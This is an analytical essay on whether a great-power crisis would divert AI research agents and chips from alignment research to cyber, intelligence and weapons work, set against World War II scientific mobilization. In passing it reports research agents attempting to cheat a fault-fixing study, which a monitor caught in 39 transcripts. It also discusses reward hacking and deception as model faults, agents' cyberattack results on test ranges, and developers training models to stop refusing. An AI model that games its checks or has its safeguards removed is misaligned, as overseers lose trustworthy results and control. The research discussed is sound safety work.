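# Diverting AI research agents to military and cyber work in a great-power crisis

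## Research agents, alignment work and the argument about a crisis

AI laboratories now use their own models as research agents, which are AI systems that carry out research tasks, such as writing code, running experiments and analyzing the results, with limited human direction. Many of these agents do capability research, which makes AI systems more able, whatever their goals. Others do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and to check that they do. A great-power crisis is a confrontation between major states in which leaders think war is likely or has begun. A government in such a crisis might want the agents for weapons, intelligence and cyber operations, much as governments wanted physicists in the Second World War. It might also want the chips they run on. The question is whether it would get the agents and chips, and what alignment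 research would lose if it did.

### What research agents do

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments (mostly writing code and assembling data), running them, and analyzing the results. An AI system can help at any stage, and its help can range from suggesting a hypothesis to carrying out all four. Agents have advanced fastest at coding. According to *When AI builds itself*, by Claude developer Anthropic, people at the company used early chatbots for short snippets of code that they copied into their own programs. Later coding agents could write and edit entire files.

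All of this requires compute, which means chips and running time on them. Training uses compute to produce a model, and inference uses it to run the trained model. An agent is a model doing work, so it uses inference compute for as long as it works, and it needs more compute for any experiment in which it trains another model. Without chips for its experiments, an agent can still read and write, but it can't test its ideas.

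In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that Claude did 26 percent of the measured work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. In August it did more than 90 percent of the work at AL3 or above, and none at AL5.

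About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If that number held around the clock, they would work 720,000 agent-hours a day, a rough indication of the scale of automated research labor (the total work research agents do, counted in agent-hours or in the human hours it replaces). The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reports that software screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August, the software blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 20,000.

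Eleven days earlier, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the humans worked. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers.

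According to the same post, however, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

The 26 percent, the 90 percent, the 30,000 agents, the 3.1 agent-workdays and the "intern" label are all self-reported. Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes two weaknesses that the company concedes: the field has no standard method for such measurements, and using AI systems to evaluate AI-made work is risky. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that an agent-workday measures how long agents run, not how much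 work a human would have done in that time, so 3.1 agent-workdays are not equivalent to three extra researchers.

Outsiders can check very little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that public knowledge of research automation depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, which is patchy. One earlier claim did get an outside check. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument with access to non-public material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that claim. Laboratories can therefore be too quick to reassure, as well as prone to hype, when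 they report on themselves.

### How far alignment research depends on agents

Laboratories want agents for alignment work because they have too few researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they have far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. They gave agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers on it.

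A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair ten known faults in small models. The faults included deception, privacy violations, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false) and reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for a goal instead of doing what the user wants).

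For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature, then five more worked on the fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result. A monitoring model checked the code for shortcuts, such as training on the test data. The target model then trained for about 30 minutes on one data-center chip, a separate program scored it, and the agent began again.

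The score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that rises from 0.40 to 0.85 on a benchmark has closed 0.45/0.60, or 75 percent, of the gap to 1.00. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve the result on even one benchmark.

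Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. In all ten cases the best method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and it still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in inference, while the human researchers in the study earned $150.

The human ideas, 30 in total, came from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety and covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the best agent method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues partly acknowledge. The humans could not revise their proposals after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The scoring rule also gives zero to any method with a weak result on one benchmark, which puts first drafts at a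 disadvantage. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that left the model's general abilities intact scored above zero.

In a further test, closer to a laboratory's real work, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early checkpoint of the more capable Opus 4.8, a version saved before most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In 60 hours Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not test whether such gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, and some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. A monitor also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 agent transcripts from the ten-fault study.

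That early checkpoint is a research model, which a laboratory uses internally and which has not been through the testing and safeguards required for release. Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and access limits that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests.

A benchmark can show whether each of the ten faults has been fixed, so nobody has to trust the agent's judgment or a reviewer's. Much alignment work has no such test, including scalable oversight (supervising models more capable than their supervisors) and getting a model to reveal what it knows. On problems of that kind, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts systematic errors that no one detects. Optimization leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, and those mistakes may not look like human ones. Humans may be unable to evaluate some of the agents' arguments. Because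 the agents share weights and training data, they may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among ten of them may be little better evidence than one agent's conclusion.

Alignment work therefore already depends on agents, but only in part. Agents can do much of the search for fixes to faults that someone has learned to measure, but humans still have to build the measurements and do most of the thinking where measurement fails. It is harder to say how much of a safety team's output comes from agents. Anthropic's 26 percent covers all its AI research and development, and Chan and colleagues noted in March that it was unclear whether safety teams gain as much from automation as other teams do. The laboratories plan to rely on agents far more than they do now. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that it could also do alignment research. Diverting agents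 in a 2028 crisis might therefore set alignment work back a good deal more than diverting them in 2026.

### The alignment window

The alignment window is the period in which AI can do useful alignment research but cannot yet cause a catastrophe. The August study suggests that the window is already open, at least for faults with good benchmarks, but nobody knows when it will close.

Some researchers expect this window to be short, mainly because agents speed up capability research too. Chan and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which AI systems make software improvements that yield more capable systems, which then find further improvements. Many copies could work in parallel for as long as there is compute to run them. Alignment research may gain less from the same agents because safety is harder to measure. A model that hides its misbehavior can get the same test results as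 a model that has none. OpenAI writes that it cannot assume alignment and safety will keep pace. The end of the window also matters more than most research deadlines because, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, losing control of AI systems more powerful than humans would be irreversible, so researchers could not learn from the failure and try again.

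The window may be longer, because compute shortages and the ordinary difficulty of fitting agents into an organization could slow the feedback loop. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, though the company thinks a complete stall in AI progress is unlikely. It is also unclear how hard alignment is, and even a short window would be long enough if the problem turns out to be easy.

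*Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes using agents first on empirical questions, such as how to detect scheming (a model's deliberate pursuit of hidden goals) and how well humans can evaluate work they could not have done themselves. The results would give people better grounds for trusting agents with the harder problems. On that plan, losing the early months of the window would also delay the later work that depends on them.

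### The diversion argument

Crisis mobilization is the rapid reassignment of civilian research capacity to military, intelligence or cyber tasks, whether by agreement, pressure or order. It becomes diversion when it takes agents or compute away from work they would otherwise have done. According to the diversion argument, a great-power crisis would make alignment research lose time that it could not recover.

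The effect of diverting agents depends as much on the length of the window for alignment research as on the length of the crisis. If half the agents doing alignment research spend six months on military tasks, the field loses three months of research, assuming a constant rate of work. That is an eighth of a two-year window but three eighths of an eight-month one.

The argument concludes that diverting research agents would have a drawback. A government facing attack might be right to accept it, and someone who believes every premise below can still favor mobilization. Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 form a chain, so the conclusion depends on all four. Premise 4 adds a separate danger, since less-tested models would come into use just as fewer agents were working on making them safe.

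1. Laboratories can switch agents and chips to military work quickly. If they could not, the crisis might well be over before the switch had taken much from anyone.

2. A government in a crisis would want the agents and chips, and could get them. Hastings-Woodhouse examines an extreme case, in which the United States centralizes advanced AI development in a single project under its own control, and she notes that experts disagree about how likely that is. If the government did not want them, or wanted them and could not get them, laboratories would lose only what they chose to volunteer.

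3. Alignment research would bear much of the cost. If the cost fell on capability research instead, mobilization could slow the approach of dangerous systems and lengthen the alignment window.

4. Governments and laboratories would deploy models with less testing, research models among them. If testing held up under pressure, the crisis would still cost research time but would not put less-tested models into dangerous work.

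5. Alignment researchers could not make up the lost work in time. If they could, perhaps by running many more agents once the crisis had passed, the diversion would amount to a delay with no lasting effect on safety.

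## How governments moved scientists into war work

Scientific mobilization means redirecting researchers and laboratories from problems they chose to problems that a war presents. The Second World War is the best-documented example of how a government in a crisis gained the use of research capacity it did not own, and of what happened to the research that scientists left behind.

Mobilization overlaps with more familiar arrangements. Under conscription, the state compels individuals to serve, usually as soldiers, regardless of their expertise. Under nationalization, it takes ownership of the laboratory. In ordinary defense contracting, a ministry buys weapons or research from firms whose business is selling them, while civilian science continues. A government can mobilize scientists without making them soldiers or owning their laboratories, and the United States did most of its wartime research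 that way.

### The American agencies

In early 1940 the US government had almost no system for moving scientists into war work. It paid for very little research outside its own laboratories except in agriculture, according to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022). On June 12, as German armies advanced through France, the engineer Vannevar Bush took President Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a committee that would put civilian scientists to work on weapons. Roosevelt approved it in less than fifteen minutes. The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) was established on June 27, more than seventeen months before the attack on Pearl Harbor brought the country into the war.

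The eight-member National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) had no laboratories of its own, and at its first meeting, on July 2, 1940, it decided to pay other institutions to do the research. One member wrote to 725 colleges and universities to ask what staff and facilities they had, and the replies became a directory known as "the Bible". For each problem, the committee looked for the institution that could start work with the fewest new people, buildings and instruments. This mattered more to the committee than cost or spreading the money around the country, and ten states eventually received 90 percent of the funds.

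A typical project began in a section of specialists, who met with officers, worked out what the military needed and drafted a plan with a budget and a list of possible contractors. The committee voted on these plans every week, and Bush made the final decision. Review could take as little as a week. Contractors usually started work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing the contract. Contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, on the understanding that they would be extended if the work progressed well. Each contract specified a problem and a due date for the final report, and left the method to the researchers.

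Institutions had to agree to do war work, and some negotiated the terms. The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) at first claimed the sole right to decide who would own any patents, and several firms refused to sign. It was asking them to take their best people off company projects, do the work at cost, and then wait for the government to decide whether they could use the resulting inventions. After long negotiations, the NDRC gave contractors the first right to patent and kept a free license for defense purposes. It also paid overhead, which was a new practice.

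The NDRC could pay for research but not for the engineering that turns a laboratory device into something a factory can make, and it had no program in military medicine. Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) by executive order on June 28, 1941, to fill both gaps. Bush ran it, and the NDRC and a new Committee on Medical Research became two of its branches.

The OSRD program spent $6.2 million in its first fiscal year, $39.6 million in its second and $142.5 million in its third. From 1941 to 1946 it spent $536 million, or more than $9 billion in 2022 prices, across more than 2,500 contracts. According to Gross and Sampat, that was ten to a hundred times what the whole federal government had previously invested in research. OSRD itself had only 850 full-time paid employees at its peak, or about 1,500 people including part-time and unpaid staff. The tens of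 thousands of scientists who did the research worked for the universities and firms that held the contracts.

The largest of these contracts went to the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, which worked on radar. In September 1940 a British mission had brought the cavity magnetron to Washington. This compact device generated microwaves powerful enough for a new kind of radar. The laboratory opened on November 11 with about thirty physicists. By the following June it had demonstrated a working airborne set, and at its peak it employed more than 4,000 people and received about a fifth of OSRD's money.

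Work on the atomic bomb, by contrast, moved from civilian agencies to the Army's Manhattan Project. The National Defense Research Committee took over federal uranium research in 1940, though some members doubted that such an uncertain project justified using scarce physicists. In mid-1941 a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible, and the work grew too large for a civilian agency to manage. By mid-1943 the Office of Scientific Research and Development had handed it to the Army, after spending about $18 million. The Army went on to spend roughly $2 billion.

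Gross and Sampat complain that people who want a wartime model for a modern problem nearly always choose the Manhattan Project, even though OSRD ran dozens of programs at once and the bomb began as one of them. The complaint applies to AI as well. A government that wanted research agents for intelligence, cyber operations and weapons design at once would be closer to OSRD's position than to the Army's in the Manhattan Project, and it might need only contracts to get them.

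### How many scientists moved, and what stopped

By October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, OSRD research involved 78 percent of the top physicists and 52 percent of the top chemists listed in the directory *American Men of Science*, according to figures Gross and Sampat take from OSRD's administrative history. The rest of the profession followed more slowly. TIME's *Science Hush-Hushed* (1942) reported that nearly three in four American physicists were working on military problems that spring, up from one in four a year before.

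An earlier report in TIME put the one in four at about 1,500 physicists, with another 100 expected each month. If both reports are roughly right, the country had some 6,000 physicists, and about 3,000 of them moved into war work in a year. That is 250 a month, more than twice the expected rate. These are a newsmagazine's round numbers, and it is unclear how anyone counted. The order of events is probably more reliable than the percentages: the most accomplished physicists went first, and most of the others followed within about a year.

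TIME also listed the work scientists had stopped. The University of Chicago had shelved 90 percent of its peacetime projects, and General Electric's laboratories had converted entirely to war work. Technicians had left the unfinished Palomar telescope for military jobs, delaying its completion until after the war. As far as the public could see, research on the atom, physicists' main interest before the war, had stopped. Edward Condon of Westinghouse said the only cyclotrons (particle accelerators) still running were making radioactive materials for medical research. The American Physical Society heard 50 papers at its Baltimore meeting instead of the usual 150 or more, and some technical journals were half as thick as before.

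Much ordinary research stopped during the war. The drop in published papers is weak evidence of this on its own, since secrecy would also have reduced publication. But American scientists had set up a voluntary committee to screen sensitive papers before publication, and the number of papers reaching it fell almost to nothing. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official account of the bomb project, attributes this to the many physicists who had gone into war work. If secrecy had been the main cause of the drop in publication, physicists would have kept sending papers for the committee to hold back.

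Instruments for teaching physics also became harder and harder to get, according to the history of the American Association of Physics Teachers, and the association pressed for higher priority in obtaining them. The need for physicists in war work was growing by an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 a year, according to the director of the American Institute of Physics, while universities produced no more than 500.

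OSRD set basic research aside deliberately. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of OSRD's leaders, thought basic research should be done before a crisis, and that during one scientists had to use what they already knew. In a 1944 letter to Bush, Roosevelt likewise described the agency's purpose as applying existing knowledge to the technical problems of the war. Scientists at the time disagreed about whether the wartime gains were worth the research set aside. A University of California scientist told TIME that two more years of war would bring as much progress in many fields as ten years of peacetime work. Bell Telephone's scientists replied, in effect, that the research that industry had shelved would have produced great advances within five years anyway. Bush expected applied science to gain in the short term but science as a whole to lose in the long term.

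By 1944 no unoccupied scientists were left, so war projects were also taking people from one another. Contractors had to drop an existing problem to accept a new one.

### Keeping scientists out of the army

The United States mobilized its scientists while drafting more than ten million men. OSRD set up an office of scientific personnel, whose duties included winning deferments (postponements of military service) for researchers at OSRD and its contractors. TIME described Bush's struggle with the Army over young researchers as a "tug of war". He argued that only the young knew enough to do the work in a field as new as electronics. Laboratories still lost many junior scientists to the draft throughout the war.

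The memory of Henry Moseley's death in the previous war influenced this effort. Moseley, perhaps the most promising British physicist of his generation, died at Gallipoli in 1915. TIME blamed the British for sending him there, although he had turned down scientific work at home because he wanted to fight. His death became a standard example of wasted talent and an argument for deciding centrally where scientists should serve.

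Draft deferments, however, went to scientists on war projects, so a young physicist who preferred to continue studying cosmic rays risked losing his. The American system kept scientists in the laboratory but gave them a strong reason to leave their own fields.

Germany let many of its scientists and technicians go to the front and made a serious effort to get them back only when the war was nearly lost. In June 1943 Hermann Göring, who headed the Reich Research Council, put the materials scientist Werner Osenberg in charge of its new planning office. Osenberg had already compiled an index of underused research capacity for the navy. His staff, which grew from about 50 to 298, extended it to all the armed forces. The index held about 2,000 cards on institutes and research organizations, as well as a list of military units that could release soldiers.

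The recall started in the autumn of 1944 and brought about 5,000 scientists and technicians back from their units. The office had another 10,000 declared indispensable so that the army could not send them to the front. American troops reached Osenberg's headquarters on April 10, 1945, so most of those who came back can have had only a few months to work. They went to companies working on armaments, so the recall did little for civilian science. Osenberg's own weapons also fared badly. An anti-aircraft rocket warhead failed completely in tests in January 1945.

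Historians disagree about how much the planning office of Germany's Reich Research Council achieved. The Council had little influence in most fields, including rocketry, so its failures are a poor guide to German weapons research overall. The case does show that bringing researchers back from the front is slow. More than a year passed between the founding of the office and the start of the recall, and much of that time was spent finding out who the scientists were and where the army had put them.

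### Britain

Britain entered the war in September 1939 and mobilized its scientists earlier than the United States. When a quarter of American physicists were on defense work, TIME wrote that American physics was steadily approaching the condition of British physics. Physicists at the University of Birmingham developed the cavity magnetron, which allowed American radar researchers to move to shorter wavelengths.

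The British codebreaking service at Bletchley Park drew on mathematical logic, a field with no obvious military use. Alan Turing, then best known for his work in logic, reported there the day after Britain declared war. In October 1941 he and three colleagues wrote directly to Winston Churchill that a staff shortage was holding up their work, and Churchill ordered that they get what they needed.

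That sort of intervention was typical, to judge by Baxter's *Scientists Against Time* (1968), which contrasts a prime minister who interfered in scientific matters with a president who did not. The book attributes the difference to organization: Roosevelt could get a quick answer from a single agency, while the British worked through a more complicated set of bodies with fewer resources. The British still produced results that the Americans admired, so a single agency with a clear chain of command was helpful but not essential.

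### Penicillin

Penicillin best supports the view that mobilization can speed up work of civilian value. Alexander Fleming had noticed its effect on bacteria in 1928, and by 1941 an Oxford group led by Howard Florey and Ernst Chain had shown that it worked in animals and in a few patients. But nearly two years of effort had yielded only enough to treat five people, and British drug companies, already stretched by the war, could not make it on a large scale. So Florey went to the United States in the summer of 1941 to look for help.

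*The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (Gross and Sampat, 2025) describes how the Committee on Medical Research, the medical branch of the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), chose which research to fund. The committee agreed on broad priorities with the military and invited proposals from universities, hospitals and firms. Panels of medical researchers and officers graded each proposal, and the committee usually followed their advice. It awarded about 570 contracts worth roughly $21 million in total, around a twentieth of OSRD's spending.

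For penicillin, persuasion mattered more than money. The committee's chairman brought together a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, and firms including Merck, Pfizer and Squibb, which agreed to share their findings. The Peoria laboratory found that adding corn steep liquor, a by-product of corn processing, to the culture increased the yield tenfold. Researchers also learned to grow the mold throughout large tanks instead of on the surface of a liquid. Doctors treated the first clinical trial patient in March 1942 and had treated 200 within a year. The War Production Board, which controlled scarce materials, then gave top priority to 21 plants, and the Justice Department promised not to prosecute the firms for cooperating.

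Monthly penicillin output rose from 425 million units in June 1943 to about 647 billion in June 1945, a roughly 1,500-fold increase. The price of a 100,000-unit package fell from $20 to less than a dollar. By 1944 production met military demand, and in 1945 civilians could get the drug as well. Gross and Sampat found that the number of scientific papers on penicillin rose from zero a year before the war to 450 a year at the wartime peak. Interest in the subject continued after the war.

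Penicillin is the best-remembered part of a medical effort that had mixed results overall. The committee spent much of its penicillin research money on trying to synthesize the drug chemically, which it had thought the more promising route, but the attempt failed. Its malaria program examined more than 14,000 compounds but struggled to find a new substitute for quinine, whose supply Japan had cut off. It did establish that an existing drug, atabrine, was safe and effective, and the military adopted it. Chloroquine, a better treatment, came too late for the war.

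It is harder to say how much mobilization added. The Oxford group had shown that penicillin worked before the Americans took it up, and some drug company would very likely have learned to mass-produce it in peacetime. Mobilization sped up the work in the United States, which had industrial capacity to spare, by getting competitors to share results they would otherwise have kept to themselves and by giving them materials ahead of other users. In Britain, which lacked spare capacity, it delayed penicillin by tying up the factories Florey needed.

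### Why some fields gained

Support for research depended mostly on its usefulness to the war, which was judged by particular problem more than by whole field. In nuclear physics, the clearest example, cyclotron experiments stopped and physicists had nowhere to study the nucleus for its own sake, while work on fission received more money than any earlier physics project. Medicine split in a similar way. American doctors had considered tropical diseases, burns and the effects of high altitude minor subjects, but the war made them urgent. Irvin Stewart, OSRD's executive secretary, wrote of the medical program that "some subjects are born of war". Research on peacetime illness had no comparable claim on the committee's money.

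Civilian control over research priorities may well have produced better weapons, but it did not protect basic research, because the civilians in charge agreed that basic research should wait. In the First World War, most American scientists who wanted to help had to accept military command, and officers decided what they worked on. In the Second, OSRD could start a project without the armed services' approval, and Bush later said that most of the worthwhile programs had begun in sections where specialists talked with officers who knew the problem in the field. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) lists the choice between setting priorities from above and from below as one of the main trade-offs in crisis research, and damage to the rest of the research system as another. The American record suggests that choosing the right way to set priorities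 does little to prevent that damage.

Exemption from military service determined whether a country still had the people to do either kind of work. The comparison between the United States and Germany suggests this, but the two countries differed in many other ways, including bombing and industrial capacity, so it can't show how much exemption contributed.

This history gives no reason to expect a crisis to help or harm all alignment research alike. Work on getting agents to follow instructions reliably might look as useful to a general as radar did. Research on supervising systems far more capable than any that exist could be postponed, as the Palomar telescope was, because it is important but not needed immediately. Leaving alignment researchers in charge of their own priorities would not protect that research if, in an emergency, they agreed with Conant.

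### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

Even a fast mobilization of physicists took a long time. Five months passed between Roosevelt's approval and the opening of the Radiation Laboratory with its thirty physicists, and it took almost two years to get three quarters of the profession into military work. Institutions had to hire people, house them and often teach them a new subject, whereas an AI agent needs new instructions and perhaps access to new data and tools. If agents can switch to new work in days, a crisis too short to have disturbed physics in 1940 could still disrupt alignment research. The agents could also return to their old work sooner than physicists could.

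Finding scientists was also a large part of the work, as the 725 letters and Osenberg's card index show. AI research agents are held by far fewer organizations, and a government that wanted Anthropic's would have one company to approach. It could also ask for more copies if there were chips to run them on, whereas physicists couldn't be copied and each one who joined a radar project was unavailable for other work. Because the scarce resource for agents is compute, whether military work displaces research depends on how much compute is idle or can be taken from other uses.

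The last difference is that war work needed the scientists' consent. Ernest Rutherford at first refused to work on submarine detection in the First World War because he believed he was about to split the atom, which he considered more important than the war. In 1942 TIME wrote that scientists no longer behaved like that, but its 1945 article *Atomic Age* reported that a few physicists had been horrified by the bomb project and refused to join. Firms also refused, over patents, and won better terms. Too few people refused for the American effort to stop, but thousands could have, so Bush had to run his agency in a way that most of them would accept.

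An AI agent can also decline a request if its developer has trained it to, but the developer can train it to stop refusing or supply a research model that never learned to refuse. Employees could still resign or refuse to set up the agents, but no one would have to persuade the agents one by one, and far fewer people would have to agree.

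## How quickly research agents and chips can change tasks

A laboratory can give an agent on its own systems new instructions, tools and data within minutes. The agent's usefulness to an army or intelligence service then depends on four conditions, which are combined in premise 1 of the diversion argument. The model must have the skills for the new work, suitable chips must be available to run it, its developer must permit tasks it would normally refuse, and it must have access to the networks and information the work requires.

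### Skill

Cyber operations include breaking into, spying on and disrupting other people's computer systems, as well as defending one's own. Much of the work is reading code, writing small programs, running them and figuring out why they failed, which research agents already do. An agent can also quickly check whether it has gained control of a machine, so it can correct itself without waiting for a person to judge the result.

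Models have quickly become good at cyberattacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a test on a cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attacks. The range imitates a company's network, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also solved a second range in 3 of 10 attempts, which the April version had failed to solve.

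Both ranges were easy targets because the model started with network access, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for the hardest so far, which has stronger security and no planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

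Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several limits of the December result. A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. No security team was watching, and the models had one narrow goal. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most real organizations. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. A military network in wartime would be a harder target, since its owners would be watching it closely and might disconnect parts of it. A real operation may also have to stay hidden for months, which none of these tests required.

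What matters most for premise 1 is that these are general-purpose models, not specialized cyber systems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that cyber ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general gains in areas such as autonomy and programming. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* is more cautious, saying that further gains could follow quickly if the ability does arise this way.

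The trends are consistent with cyber skill being a by-product of software engineering skill. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. METR's results for software engineering, "a skillset related to cyber, but broader", implied a doubling time of 4.2 months. The similar rates do not prove that one skill produces the other, because developers may have trained their models for both. Either way, a laboratory whose agents write its research code probably has agents that can do a good deal of cyber work.

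Research agents are less suited to intelligence analysis. An analyst gathers reports, decides which to believe and estimates what another government will do. Agents that survey research literature can already do some of the gathering and summarizing. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, predicts large benefits here because analysts must combine a lot of information under time pressure. But a program can't test an estimate of a foreign leader's intentions the way it can test code, and events may not show whether the estimate was right until months later, if ever. The paper notes that models trained to write analysis may learn to appear rigorous without being rigorous. Adversaries also try to mislead analysts, and an agent that has spent its time on AI experiments has had little practice with deceptive sources.

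Weapons design includes problems of both kinds. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) was written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. It describes problems that require doctoral-level expertise in several fields but have solutions that are easy to check, such as finding new mathematics for breaking codes and detecting undersea vehicles.

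Much encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring, or splitting a very large number into the primes that multiply to make it. Half a dozen mathematicians might produce one promising idea for a faster method in a year, for perhaps a million dollars. The Los Alamos paper estimates that agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. All thousand may be useless, but at that price agents could be worth using even if each attempt had only a tiny fraction of a good human team's chance of success.

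Work that has to end in a physical product takes longer. A computer can check a factoring algorithm, but a new missile needs materials, factories and flight tests. Generous and colleagues acknowledge that even modest changes to an existing warhead typically take a decade. Agents could start on such a project within days and still produce nothing usable before a six-month crisis ended. Some of the advances the paper cites came from specialized systems, such as a weather model that runs 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation, and are weak evidence of what Anthropic's or OpenAI's research agents could do for a weapons laboratory.

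People lose more than research agents do by changing fields. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) measured how far millions of papers and patents had taken their authors from their previous work. For papers, it compared the journals a researcher cited with those the same researcher had cited before. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new work tended to have. This pivot penalty appeared in nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades. It also applied to scientists who turned to COVID-19, an emergency that, like a mobilization, pulled people into an unfamiliar subject. However, citations are a poor measure of usefulness in a war, and many nuclear physicists did very well at radar.

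A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, hold material from cryptography, chemistry and military history, and every new copy starts with all of it. Generous and colleagues argue that AI therefore escapes a limit on human discovery, which slows down when the people who know the relevant ideas don't know one another. That is probably right about knowledge, but agents still have specialties. As CNAS explains, a growing share of recent progress comes from rewarding models for completing tasks such as math problems and coding, so agents have had more practice at some tasks than others. The tools and tests that make them productive in AI research are also tailored to that field. And the people who set the agents' tasks and judge their results would be changing fields too, and would face the usual penalty for doing so.

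### Chips

Agents need chips for inference, and most of the chips a large laboratory uses for training could also run inference. Both tasks consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and the main families of AI chips, including graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, can do both. For example, IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) describes a deal that gives Anthropic roughly 220,000 Nvidia GPUs at one site for both training and inference.

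When a laboratory trains a large model, thousands of chips exchange results constantly for weeks or months, so they need very fast connections and usually sit in the same place. Running a copy of a finished model takes only a small group of chips. An operator can therefore divide a training cluster into many small groups and run agents on each, but can't easily turn chips scattered among small data centers into a training cluster. A crisis would require the easier conversion, from training to running agents. The laboratory could also save a half-finished training run and resume it later, losing little except time.

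Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", meaning that one part can stand in for another. The company allocates this pool among research, model development, customers and internal use. Each family of chips needs its own software, but Anthropic has built a coordination layer that spreads work across all four families, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* described a strategy of using three of these families, and Anthropic has since added AMD's.

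In the same filing, Gan reports, Anthropic warns that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly. Gan suggests that this could happen to compute built for training once training ends. The warning is compatible with the filing's claim of flexibility, because that claim is about work Anthropic already does and the warning is about needs it may not have foreseen. Both are addressed to investors, and a company selling shares has reason to advertise its flexibility and to list every risk it can think of. Military agents looking for flaws in software would use the chips as other coding agents do, but if the work had to happen inside a secure government building, most of the chips would be in the wrong place.

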